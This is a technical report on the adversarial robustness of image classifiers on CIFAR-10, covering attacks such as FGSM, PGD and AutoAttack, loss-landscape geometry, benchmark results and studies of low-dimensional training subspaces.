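# Loss landscapes, weight subspaces and the adversarial robustness of neural networks

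## Adversarial examples and the two loss surfaces

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving right answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Neural networks that classify images have very little of it by default. A network that correctly labels about 95 in 100 ordinary test photographs can get all of them wrong once an attacker has changed the pixels by amounts that most people would not notice. One line of research looks for the reason in the geometry of training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its error, which can be pictured as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. The shape of the surface around the place where training stops, and the few directions in which the weights moved to get there, might explain how easily an attacker can fool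 the trained network. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because "the surface" can mean several different things.

The classifier is a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is an input and $w$ is the list of weights. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. The loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The rest of this report refers to both input space, in which each point is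 an image, and weight space, in which each point is a complete set of weights.

### The threat model and the one-step attack

An adversarial example for a picture $x$ is a changed picture $x+\delta$ that the network misclassifies, where no entry of $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, independently of the others. The limit and an assumption about what the attacker knows (usually everything, including the weights) together make up the threat model.

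The perturbation limit of 8/255 is a conventional stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little without the limit. For one small network design trained with a ten-step attack, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

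*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n = 3072$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, that is about $96m$. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is about $1.7m$ (for weights of equal size). A network can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail badly when someone deliberately chooses a change of the same size per pixel.

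Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, applies this to a whole network. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each number that can vary. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in its uphill direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(w; x, y)\right).$$

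On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the much looser limit of 0.25, FGSM raised one network's error to 89.4%. Training on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced that error only to 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

The arithmetic assumes that the network is roughly linear between the picture and its altered copy. A network that uses the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, as many do, is exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the regions along the line from a picture to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different regions, and the line crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the strict form of the linear explanation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small changes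 add up, since a line can cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each.

### Stronger attacks, and why they matter

FGSM takes one long step on the strength of the slope at the starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many short steps instead. Their attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it in fact climbs):

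$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w; x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to it. The attack starts at a random point within the limit. Restarting it $10^5$ times around single pictures, they found many separate peaks of the loss, far apart from each other but of nearly equal height. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

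Measured robustness depends on the attack. One of their networks classified 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true one, because it may include pictures that another attack would cause the network to misclassify.

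The gap becomes extreme when the defender trains against the weak attack. At the larger perturbation limits, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM generates but had no robustness to PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD.

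PGD can flatter a defence as well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put part of the blame on its fixed step size and part on the cross-entropy loss. With logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no slope to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision or removing any adversarial example. PGD achieved little against one published defence, whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. After Croce and Hein divided the defence's logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much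 more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein tried the suite on over 50 published models, and in all but two cases the robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, it was more than 10 points lower. They offered the suite as a minimum test, and defences sometimes pass it but fail later.

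### Three surfaces

With attacks in hand one can say what training for robustness means. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_w L_{\text{rob}}(w), \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(w; x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Adversarial training approximately minimizes $L_{\text{rob}}$. At each step, the trainer attacks the current batch of images with the weights fixed, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The worst $\delta$ changes with the weights, so it is not obvious that this update lowers $L_{\text{rob}}$. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the robust loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

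There are now three functions that people call the loss landscape.

- The standard loss over weights, $L_{\text{std}}(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w; x, y)]$, is the surface that ordinary training descends.
- The robust loss over weights, $L_{\text{rob}}(w)$, lives on the same weight space. It is never below the standard loss, because $\delta = 0$ is among the allowed changes.
- The loss over inputs, $\delta \mapsto \ell(w; x+\delta, y)$, has the weights fixed and the picture varying. Attacks climb it, and there is a separate one for every picture and every setting of the weights.

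A linear classifier with two classes shows how far the standard and robust loss surfaces can diverge. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, the score $w \cdot x$, and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$. For this classifier, FGSM is the exact worst-case attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. It reduces the margin $y\, w \cdot x$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, the perturbation limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose all 3,072 weights have absolute value $m$ and the margin on some picture is $50m$. With $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the standard loss is 0.007 and the robust loss is 4.65. Doubling all the weights lowers the standard loss to 0.00005 but raises the robust loss to 9.28. So a point that is low or flat on the standard surface is not necessarily low or flat on the robust surface.

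Researchers sometimes compute a fourth surface by accident, when they attack the images once, at the weights $w$, and reuse the attacked images as they vary the weights. This surface lies below the true robust loss nearly everywhere except at $w$. For this reason, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rerun the attack at every point. They also distinguish robust loss from robust accuracy. AutoAttack stops as soon as it finds a misclassified image, so it can estimate the accuracy, but estimating the loss requires an attack such as PGD that keeps increasing the loss after misclassification.

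### Two ways to lose robustness in training

Catastrophic overfitting, a term from *Fast is better than free* (2020), is the sudden collapse of robust accuracy, often to zero, during adversarial training with a one-step attack. In *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021), Li, Wu and colleagues recorded a run in which accuracy against twenty-step PGD fell to zero within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy against FGSM on the training images jumped.

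Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also occurs in multi-step training. The robust loss on training images keeps falling, while the robust loss on test images stops falling and starts to rise. In Stutz and colleagues' run on CIFAR-10, the robust test loss began rising shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, 40% of the way through training, and eventually reached about 4. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would have given a loss of 2.3.

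### Curvature, and weights that move without changing anything

Geometric explanations of these failures mostly use curvature. The gradient records the slopes of the loss, and the Hessian records how those slopes change. The Hessian is a square matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column for each variable. A step in most directions also changes the slope in perpendicular directions, but a step along an eigenvector does not, and the curvature along each eigenvector is a single number, its eigenvalue. At a minimum, a step of length $t$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$. With $\lambda = 1990$, a step of 0.01 raises it by about 0.1. A minimum is called sharp when its top eigenvalue is large, which means the loss rises steeply in at least one direction. The input Hessian is a separate matrix, constructed in the same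 way from the loss as a function of the inputs.

The difficulty is that the weights are a redundant description of the network. Take one input, two ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x) = a_1 \text{ReLU}(b_1 x) + a_2 \text{ReLU}(b_2 x),$$

with $(b_1, b_2, a_1, a_2) = (2, -1, 3, 1)$, so that $f(1) = 6$ and $f(-1) = 1$.

Swapping the two units gives $(-1, 2, 1, 3)$. The function is unchanged, because the sum has the same two terms in the other order, but the point in weight space has moved by $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1. The midpoint between the two points is $(0.5, 0.5, 2, 2)$, where $f(1) = 2$ and $f(-1) = 0$, so the network there computes a different function. A layer with $k$ units can be reordered in $k!$ ways, over 3.6 million for ten units. The distance between two trained networks, or the loss on the line between them, may therefore reflect only the order in which their units happen to be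 numbered.

Rescaling can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function, just as swapping can change distance. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives $(20, -10, 0.3, 0.1)$ and leaves the function unchanged. The curvature of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(1) - y)^2$ rises from 4 to 400 along $a_1$ and falls from 9 to 0.09 along $b_1$. Increasing $c$ further can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

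The same thing happens in full-sized networks. Stutz and colleagues took an adversarially trained network whose top Hessian eigenvalue was 1990. Scaling its weights up lowered the eigenvalue to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7936, but neither affected robustness. Both times, the eigenvalue changed by close to the factor of four expected from doubling or halving all the weights without changing the network's function.

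This is a problem for any geometric claim about robustness, because robustness depends only on the function the network computes. Swapping and rescaling don't change the loss over inputs, so every attack gives the same result as before. A quantity that changes under these operations therefore cannot by itself explain why a network is robust. It could still be a useful indicator, since training does not reach all equivalent settings equally often and networks trained by the same procedure may have comparable scales, but this has to be shown for each case.

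Stutz and colleagues address this by measuring each perturbation relative to the layer it acts on. They allow a change $\nu$ to the weights only if, in every layer $l$, $\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi \|w^{(l)}\|_2$ for a fixed fraction $\xi$. If a layer's weights are ten times larger, the allowed changes to them are also ten times larger, so the rescaling above no longer affects the comparison. This only partly solves the problem, because one can also rescale a single unit, multiplying $b_1$ by 10 and dividing $a_1$ by 10 while leaving the second unit alone. That changes the relative sizes of the weights within each layer, which a per-layer norm does not correct for.

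### Where the benchmark stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established for them, starting with AutoAttack. In April 2026 the top entry was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% by this measure. It is a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, 16 times the basic width) trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The test is also unchanged in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which uses 8/255 and AutoAttack.

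*MeanSparse* (2024) added an operation to that same network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, and reported a record of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the operation then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless lists the modified network as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Unmodified pictures | AutoAttack | Best known |
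|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| *Fast is better than free* | 83.34% | 43.21% | 43.21% |
| *MeanSparse* | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Bunzel reports that the 98 robust models on this leaderboard have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unmodified pictures, they are still less accurate than standard networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 points.

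Most experiments on weight geometry use far smaller networks than the leader, often a PreActResNet-18, and few of them add synthetic images. The best PreActResNet-18 on the list reaches 58.50%, and it was trained with 100 million generated images. A result near 50% from 2020 or 2021 was good for the network's size and training data, though it is now more than 20 points below the best.

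## Four meanings of low-dimensional training

Weight space has one dimension per weight, so even a small image classifier trains in a space of tens of thousands of dimensions. Researchers still often call training low-dimensional, by which they mean at least four different things. A network might be able to learn while moving only along a few random directions. Its gradient might point along a few steep directions. Its weights might stay close to a small subspace (the points reachable by combining a few fixed directions) during training. Or many different networks might pass through much the same predictions as they train. The original experiments for all four claims used the standard loss and unmodified test inputs. The third claim, about the path of the weights, is the one that researchers have since extended to adversarial training, in *Subspace Adversarial Training*.

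### Learning in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, start from a toy problem with 1,000 weights. The loss is zero when the first hundred weights sum to 1, the second hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of these ten conditions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions that the solution set lacks,

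$$d_{\text{int}} = D - s,$$

where $D$ is the number of weights and $s$ is the dimension of the solution set, so here it is 10. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a randomly placed line almost always hits a given plane and almost always misses a given line. In the same way, a random subspace of 10 or more dimensions almost surely meets the toy problem's solution set, and one of 9 dimensions almost surely misses it.

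Nobody can write down the solution set of a real network, so they search for it by experiment. They set $w = w_0 + Pz$, where $w_0$ is a random starting point and $P$ is a matrix whose $d$ columns are random directions of length 1. Both stay frozen, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$. They increase $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training gives. (Demanding all of it gave unstable figures, sometimes almost as high as $D$.)

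| Task and network | Weights | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, LeNet (a small convolutional network) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels, LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

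The dimension depends much more on the task than on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24.1, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra weights mostly made the solution set larger, partly because some weight directions are orthogonal to the data and do not affect the output on it. But the dimension is not low on ImageNet, where it is over 40% of the number of weights.

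On CIFAR-10 the 90% bar corresponds to an accuracy of only about 50%. With a bar like this, the formula above would also give zero. If a network's loss is strictly below some threshold, so is the loss of every network close enough to it, in all $D$ directions, so the set of good-enough networks has the full dimension $D$. The measured figure is better read as the number of random directions an optimiser needs before it can usually reach a good region. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) makes the related point that such an estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimiser. In its experiments, deleting a network's smallest weights and retraining the rest often gave a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than random subspaces needed.

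Researchers still use the method. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained in only 10 random dimensions to solve a differential equation reached the same loss as full training, though more slowly.

Because the directions are random, successful training in such a subspace shows only that solutions are plentiful. It does not show which directions ordinary training follows, and it reveals little about robustness. A network's robust loss is never lower than its standard loss, so a random subspace that contains a network with robust loss below some value also contains one with standard loss below that value. The reverse does not always hold. Robust training to the same target loss should therefore need at least as many random directions, and might need far more, but Li, Farkhoor and colleagues did not test this.

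### The steepest directions

Most networks train by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes a step downhill. The step is the gradient times a number called the learning rate. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, asked how this gradient lies relative to the curvature of the loss. For a classifier with $k$ classes, the Hessian of the loss over weights typically has $k$ large eigenvalues and a great many small ones. The $k$ eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the top, or dominant, subspace, and all the directions orthogonal to them make up the bulk. If $g$ is the gradient and $g_{\text{top}}$ is its part in the top subspace, the share of the gradient there is

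$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The share of the gradient in the top subspace started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training, for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. So on CIFAR-10 almost the entire gradient lay in ten directions, out of millions for the ResNet. After about 100 steps, the top subspace changed little over the rest of the measured training, whereas the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors soon drifted away.

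Gur-Ari and colleagues tentatively concluded from this that learning might happen inside a tiny, slowly changing subspace. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g\|^2$. If $g_{\text{top}}$ is nearly all of $g$, a step along $g_{\text{top}}$ alone should lower the loss by nearly as much, as long as the loss is close to linear over the step.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tried it. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer (the design behind language models) on 1,000 sentences. Once the length of $g_{\text{top}}$ averaged more than 95% of the length of $g$, they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each step in the dominant subspace, which they recomputed every time, and Bulk-SGD keeps only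 the rest.

The training loss stopped falling with Dom-SGD and rose slowly in the long run. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as fast as ordinary SGD, even though most of each step had been removed. At the time of the switch, the convolutional network was at about 53% training accuracy and the transformer at 69%, so both still had plenty to learn.

They explain the result with a loss that has only two weights,

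$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2).$$

This loss surface is a long valley, steep across ($x$) and nearly flat along its floor ($y$). At the point $(0.01, 0.5)$ the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, so 99.9% of its length lies in the steep direction. The loss there is 0.175, but the steep direction contributes only 0.05 of it. Only moving along $y$ can remove the remaining 0.125.

Under SGD, $x$ doesn't stay at zero. Song and colleagues imitate the randomness of batches by randomly adding $100xy$ to the loss or subtracting it at each step. On the valley floor, each batch then has a slope of $\pm 100y$ in the steep direction. SGD keeps pushing the weights slightly up the walls, where the gradient mostly points back down to the floor. A single step along that gradient lowers the loss, but the noise of the next batches raises it again.

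If this explanation is right, the alignment should vanish without the noise, and it did. Switching a network from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set quickly reduced the share of the gradient in the dominant directions to near zero, and switching from full-batch descent to SGD raised it to near 1. Yet the two methods followed almost the same path through weight space. Full-batch descent with a large learning rate does show the alignment, because the weights then bounce between the walls, but restricting the steps to the dominant directions still stopped the learning. Training under the same restriction also failed with momentum, Adam (an optimiser that adapts its step sizes) and sharpness-aware minimisation (a method that looks for flat regions).

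Later experiments gave similar results. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step on a small subset of CIFAR-10 and often matched or beat the accuracy of SGD, although some runs diverged. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the dominant part of the steps mostly affected the stability of training, while rescaling the bulk part mostly affected its speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the comparison with several copies of a network that train separately and periodically average their weights. Dominant-only updates stalled or diverged, while bulk-only updates matched normal training.

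So the gradient of SGD concentrates in a few directions, but the network learns in others. (*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" differently, defining its directions by how the final weights depend on the initial ones. Training inside that bulk makes no progress.) The Hessian experiments used the standard loss. The robust loss has a different Hessian, whose top directions may or may not play the same part in adversarial training.

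### The path of the weights

A third line of work studies the path the weights take during training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, save the weights at intervals during an ordinary training run, find the few directions that best fit the saved points, and train the network again from the same starting weights along those directions only. They call the step that finds the directions Dynamic Linear Dimensionality Reduction (DLDR).

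Suppose a network has $n$ weights and the run leaves $t$ checkpoints $w_1, \dots, w_t$. DLDR subtracts their mean $\bar w$ from each and sets the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$. It then looks for the $d$ orthogonal directions along which these columns vary most, which is principal component analysis, or PCA. The direct route goes through the matrix $WW^\top$, which for a network with 78,330 weights has about 6 billion entries. The much smaller matrix $W^\top W$, with $t$ rows and $t$ columns, contains the same information. If $v_i$ is one of its eigenvectors, of length 1 and with eigenvalue $\sigma_i^2$, the corresponding direction in weight space is

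$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i} W v_i,$$

and $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is the share of the variance along it.

Take a network with four weights and three checkpoints, $(0,0,0,0)$, $(0,3,0,3)$ and $(3,3,3,3)$. Their mean is $(1,2,1,2)$, so the centred checkpoints are $(-1,-2,-1,-2)$, $(-1,1,-1,1)$ and $(2,1,2,1)$. The products of each pair give

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -2 & -8 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ -8 & -2 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

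Its eigenvectors are proportional to $(-1,0,1)$, $(1,-2,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, with eigenvalues 18, 6 and 0. Applying the formula to the first two gives the weight directions $u_1 = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $u_2 = (\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The direction $u_1$ accounts for 18/24 = 75% of the variance, and $u_2$ accounts for the other 25%.

We now retrain from $(0,0,0,0)$. At each step, we calculate the full gradient but keep only its component along $u_1$. A gradient of $(4,0,0,0)$ has the component 2, which corresponds to the vector $(1,1,1,1)$ in weight space, so all four weights move by the same amount. Training can still reach the last checkpoint, $(3,3,3,3)$, but not the middle one. The network keeps all four weights, but a single number controls them.

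For their main experiment, Li, Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet8, a small network with 78,330 weights, on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint after each of 30 epochs. Five directions accounted for over 90% of the variance among the checkpoints. They kept 15 directions and retrained the network within them from the original starting point. It reached 85.18% test accuracy, compared with 83.84% for ordinary training. They report that the same design had reached 58.35% when trained in random subspaces with 7,982 dimensions, or 70.26% when the random directions were redrawn at every step.

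On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, they tried 11 larger networks with up to 28.5 million weights, always keeping 40 directions. VGG11, the largest, had a test accuracy of 58.38% after 50 epochs and 68.87% after the full 200. Retraining it in the subspace built from the first 50 epochs' checkpoints gave 68.72%. This is the most impressive result, because those checkpoints all precede the cut in learning rate that normally produces the late jump in accuracy. With 100 checkpoints, all 11 networks came within half a point of full training or exceeded it. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 reached 69.72% with 120 directions and a more elaborate optimiser, against 69.79% for ordinary training.

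A random subspace contains no information about the data, so training within it fits only 7,982 numbers. DLDR's figure of 15 directions, however, understates how many numbers are fitted to the data, because finding those directions first requires a full training run in the whole weight space, and the directions themselves consist of over a million fitted numbers. Li, Tan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect few directions, but it assumes infinitely wide networks whose behaviour stays close to linear in the weights, and they call these conditions too ideal.

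They claim robustness to wrong training labels. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, ordinary training ended at 24.8% test accuracy and training in 30 directions ended at 51.0%. They did not test the networks against adversarial inputs.

### Random walks look low-dimensional too

Some of the apparent structure in a training path follows from arithmetic alone. Centred checkpoints always sum to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others, and $t$ checkpoints span at most $t-1$ directions. This is why the example had a zero eigenvalue. The 30 checkpoints of ResNet8 span at most 29 directions out of 78,330, however the weights moved between checkpoints. Li, Tan and colleagues kept 40 directions from 50 checkpoints, which span at most 49.

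The concentration of variance within those directions is also less telling than it looks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA finds in a random walk, where every step is independent of the ones before. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, the $k$-th component holds the share

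$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component alone has 61%, and the first five have 89% between them. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions fitted the formula closely. The limit of a long walk isn't essential either. For a walk with exactly 30 points, the first five components still hold 89% and the first 15 hold 97%. The "over 90%" for ResNet8 is therefore close to what aimless wandering would give.

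The four-weight example shows why this happens. The two steps in its path, $(0,3,0,3)$ and $(3,0,3,0)$, are equally long and at right angles, so neither direction is preferred. PCA still puts 75% of the variance in one component, because the first and last checkpoints are further from each other than either is from the middle one. Random steps in a space with many dimensions are also almost always nearly at right angles, and over a long walk the distance between early and late points accounts for most of the variance.

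Real training isn't quite a random walk. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the variance of the first PCA component was larger than the random-walk formula predicts, especially late in training, while the other variances roughly followed the formula. This is the pattern of a random walk with drift. They also considered random walks in a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others, and found that the shallow directions come to dominate the PCA. Li, Tan and colleagues cite the result of Gur-Ari and colleagues as agreeing with their own. The bowl result fits badly with that claim, because Gur-Ari's directions are the steepest ones, and a subspace fitted to checkpoints probably consists mostly of shallow ones.

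A high share of variance in a few components is therefore evidence of low-dimensional training only if it clearly exceeds the share for a random walk with the same number of points. Retraining the network along only those components is a much better test. If the checkpoints had come from a pure random walk, their principal directions would be random too. The network reaches only 58.35% accuracy with 7,982 random directions, so 15 would be nearly useless. DLDR passes this test for standard accuracy.

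The corresponding test for robustness is to train adversarially inside the extracted subspace, then attack the network with a stronger attack than the one used in training. The network would have to be at least as robust as one trained adversarially on all its weights. It would also have to be more robust than one trained adversarially in a random subspace of the same dimension, since otherwise any benefit might come from having fewer parameters to adjust rather than from the particular path training took.

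A compact description of the training path would not be enough for this. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced each checkpoint of an MNIST network with about 50,000 weights to a single number, computed from that checkpoint's distances to the others. The sequence of numbers could still be used to tell whether tiny differences in the starting weights grew exponentially during training. But nobody could recover the weights from the sequence or train the network by adjusting it.

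### One manifold of predictions

The last claim is about networks' predictions rather than their weights. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, describe a network by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every picture in a fixed set. For each of the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the ten probabilities sum to 1, so only nine are independent. Each network is therefore a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, which they call prediction space. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units are at the same point, and one can also compare networks of different designs, which don't share a weight space.

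If network $u$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_u^n(c)$ on picture $n$, the distance between two networks is

$$d_B(u, v) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\, p_v^n(c)}.$$

The distance between two networks' predictions is zero when they agree on every probability. For a single image and two classes, the distance between the predictions $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$ is 0.11. Mao and colleagues then used a method related to PCA that starts from a table of such distances and places the networks in as few dimensions as possible.

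They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the design, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and random starting weights. With about 70 checkpoints per run, this gave 151,407 points in prediction space. Three dimensions captured 76% of what they call the explained stress, which measures how well the distances between points are preserved in fewer dimensions, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. On ImageNet, with 792 points from far fewer runs, they captured 84% and 96%. Networks of different designs followed distinguishable paths, but the optimiser and the regularisation had little effect on the path. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design and moved further along it with each update. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when they trained on the true ones.

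The random-walk objection has less force here, because thousands of independent random walks would go in different directions and no three dimensions could hold them all. For a single training run, 76% would be unremarkable, since the formula for explained stress gives about 92% in three dimensions for the variances of one long random walk. The runs in this experiment do have something in common, which is partly unsurprising, since most of them start near uniform guessing and end near the correct labels of the same pictures. But they also share a detour from the shortest route between those two points, and this needs explaining.

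A shared route through prediction space does not provide a small set of weight directions to train in. It can also hide large differences between networks. The median test error was 39.7% for the fully connected networks and 9.6% for the large residual ones, though both had learned the training pictures almost perfectly. Differences in robustness are even easier to miss, because the coordinates record only predictions on unmodified pictures. Two networks could occupy the same point and give completely different answers once an attacker changes the pixels. The variations that Mao and colleagues list do not include adversarial training, so their data do not show whether robust networks follow the same route. Finding out would require adding predictions on attacked pictures as coordinates.

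## Weight directions that training leaves unchanged

If training moves the weights along only a few directions, their components along all other directions keep their initial values. In a network's first layer, the data exactly determine some of these unchanged directions, which provide the most direct argument linking the structure of the weights to adversarial examples. The weights' components along these directions are still random, and an attacker can exploit them.

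Take a unit in the first layer with weights $w_i$ and input $z_i = w_i \cdot x$. The loss depends on $w_i$ only through $z_i$, so on a training example $x_j$ the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{w_i} \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, x_j = c_{ij}\, x_j,$$

which is a number times the example itself. Suppose all the training examples lie in a linear subspace, and let $q$ be a direction orthogonal to it, so that $q \cdot x_j = 0$ for every $j$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the component of $w_i$ along $q$ to

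$$q \cdot \Big(w_i - \eta \sum_j c_{ij}\, x_j\Big) = q \cdot w_i - \eta \sum_j c_{ij}\,(q \cdot x_j) = q \cdot w_i,$$

so it doesn't change at all. This holds for any number of later layers, for any loss on the network's output, and for random batches as well as the full training set. It fails with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It usually fails with Adam too, because Adam rescales each coordinate of the step separately and so turns the step out of the data subspace.

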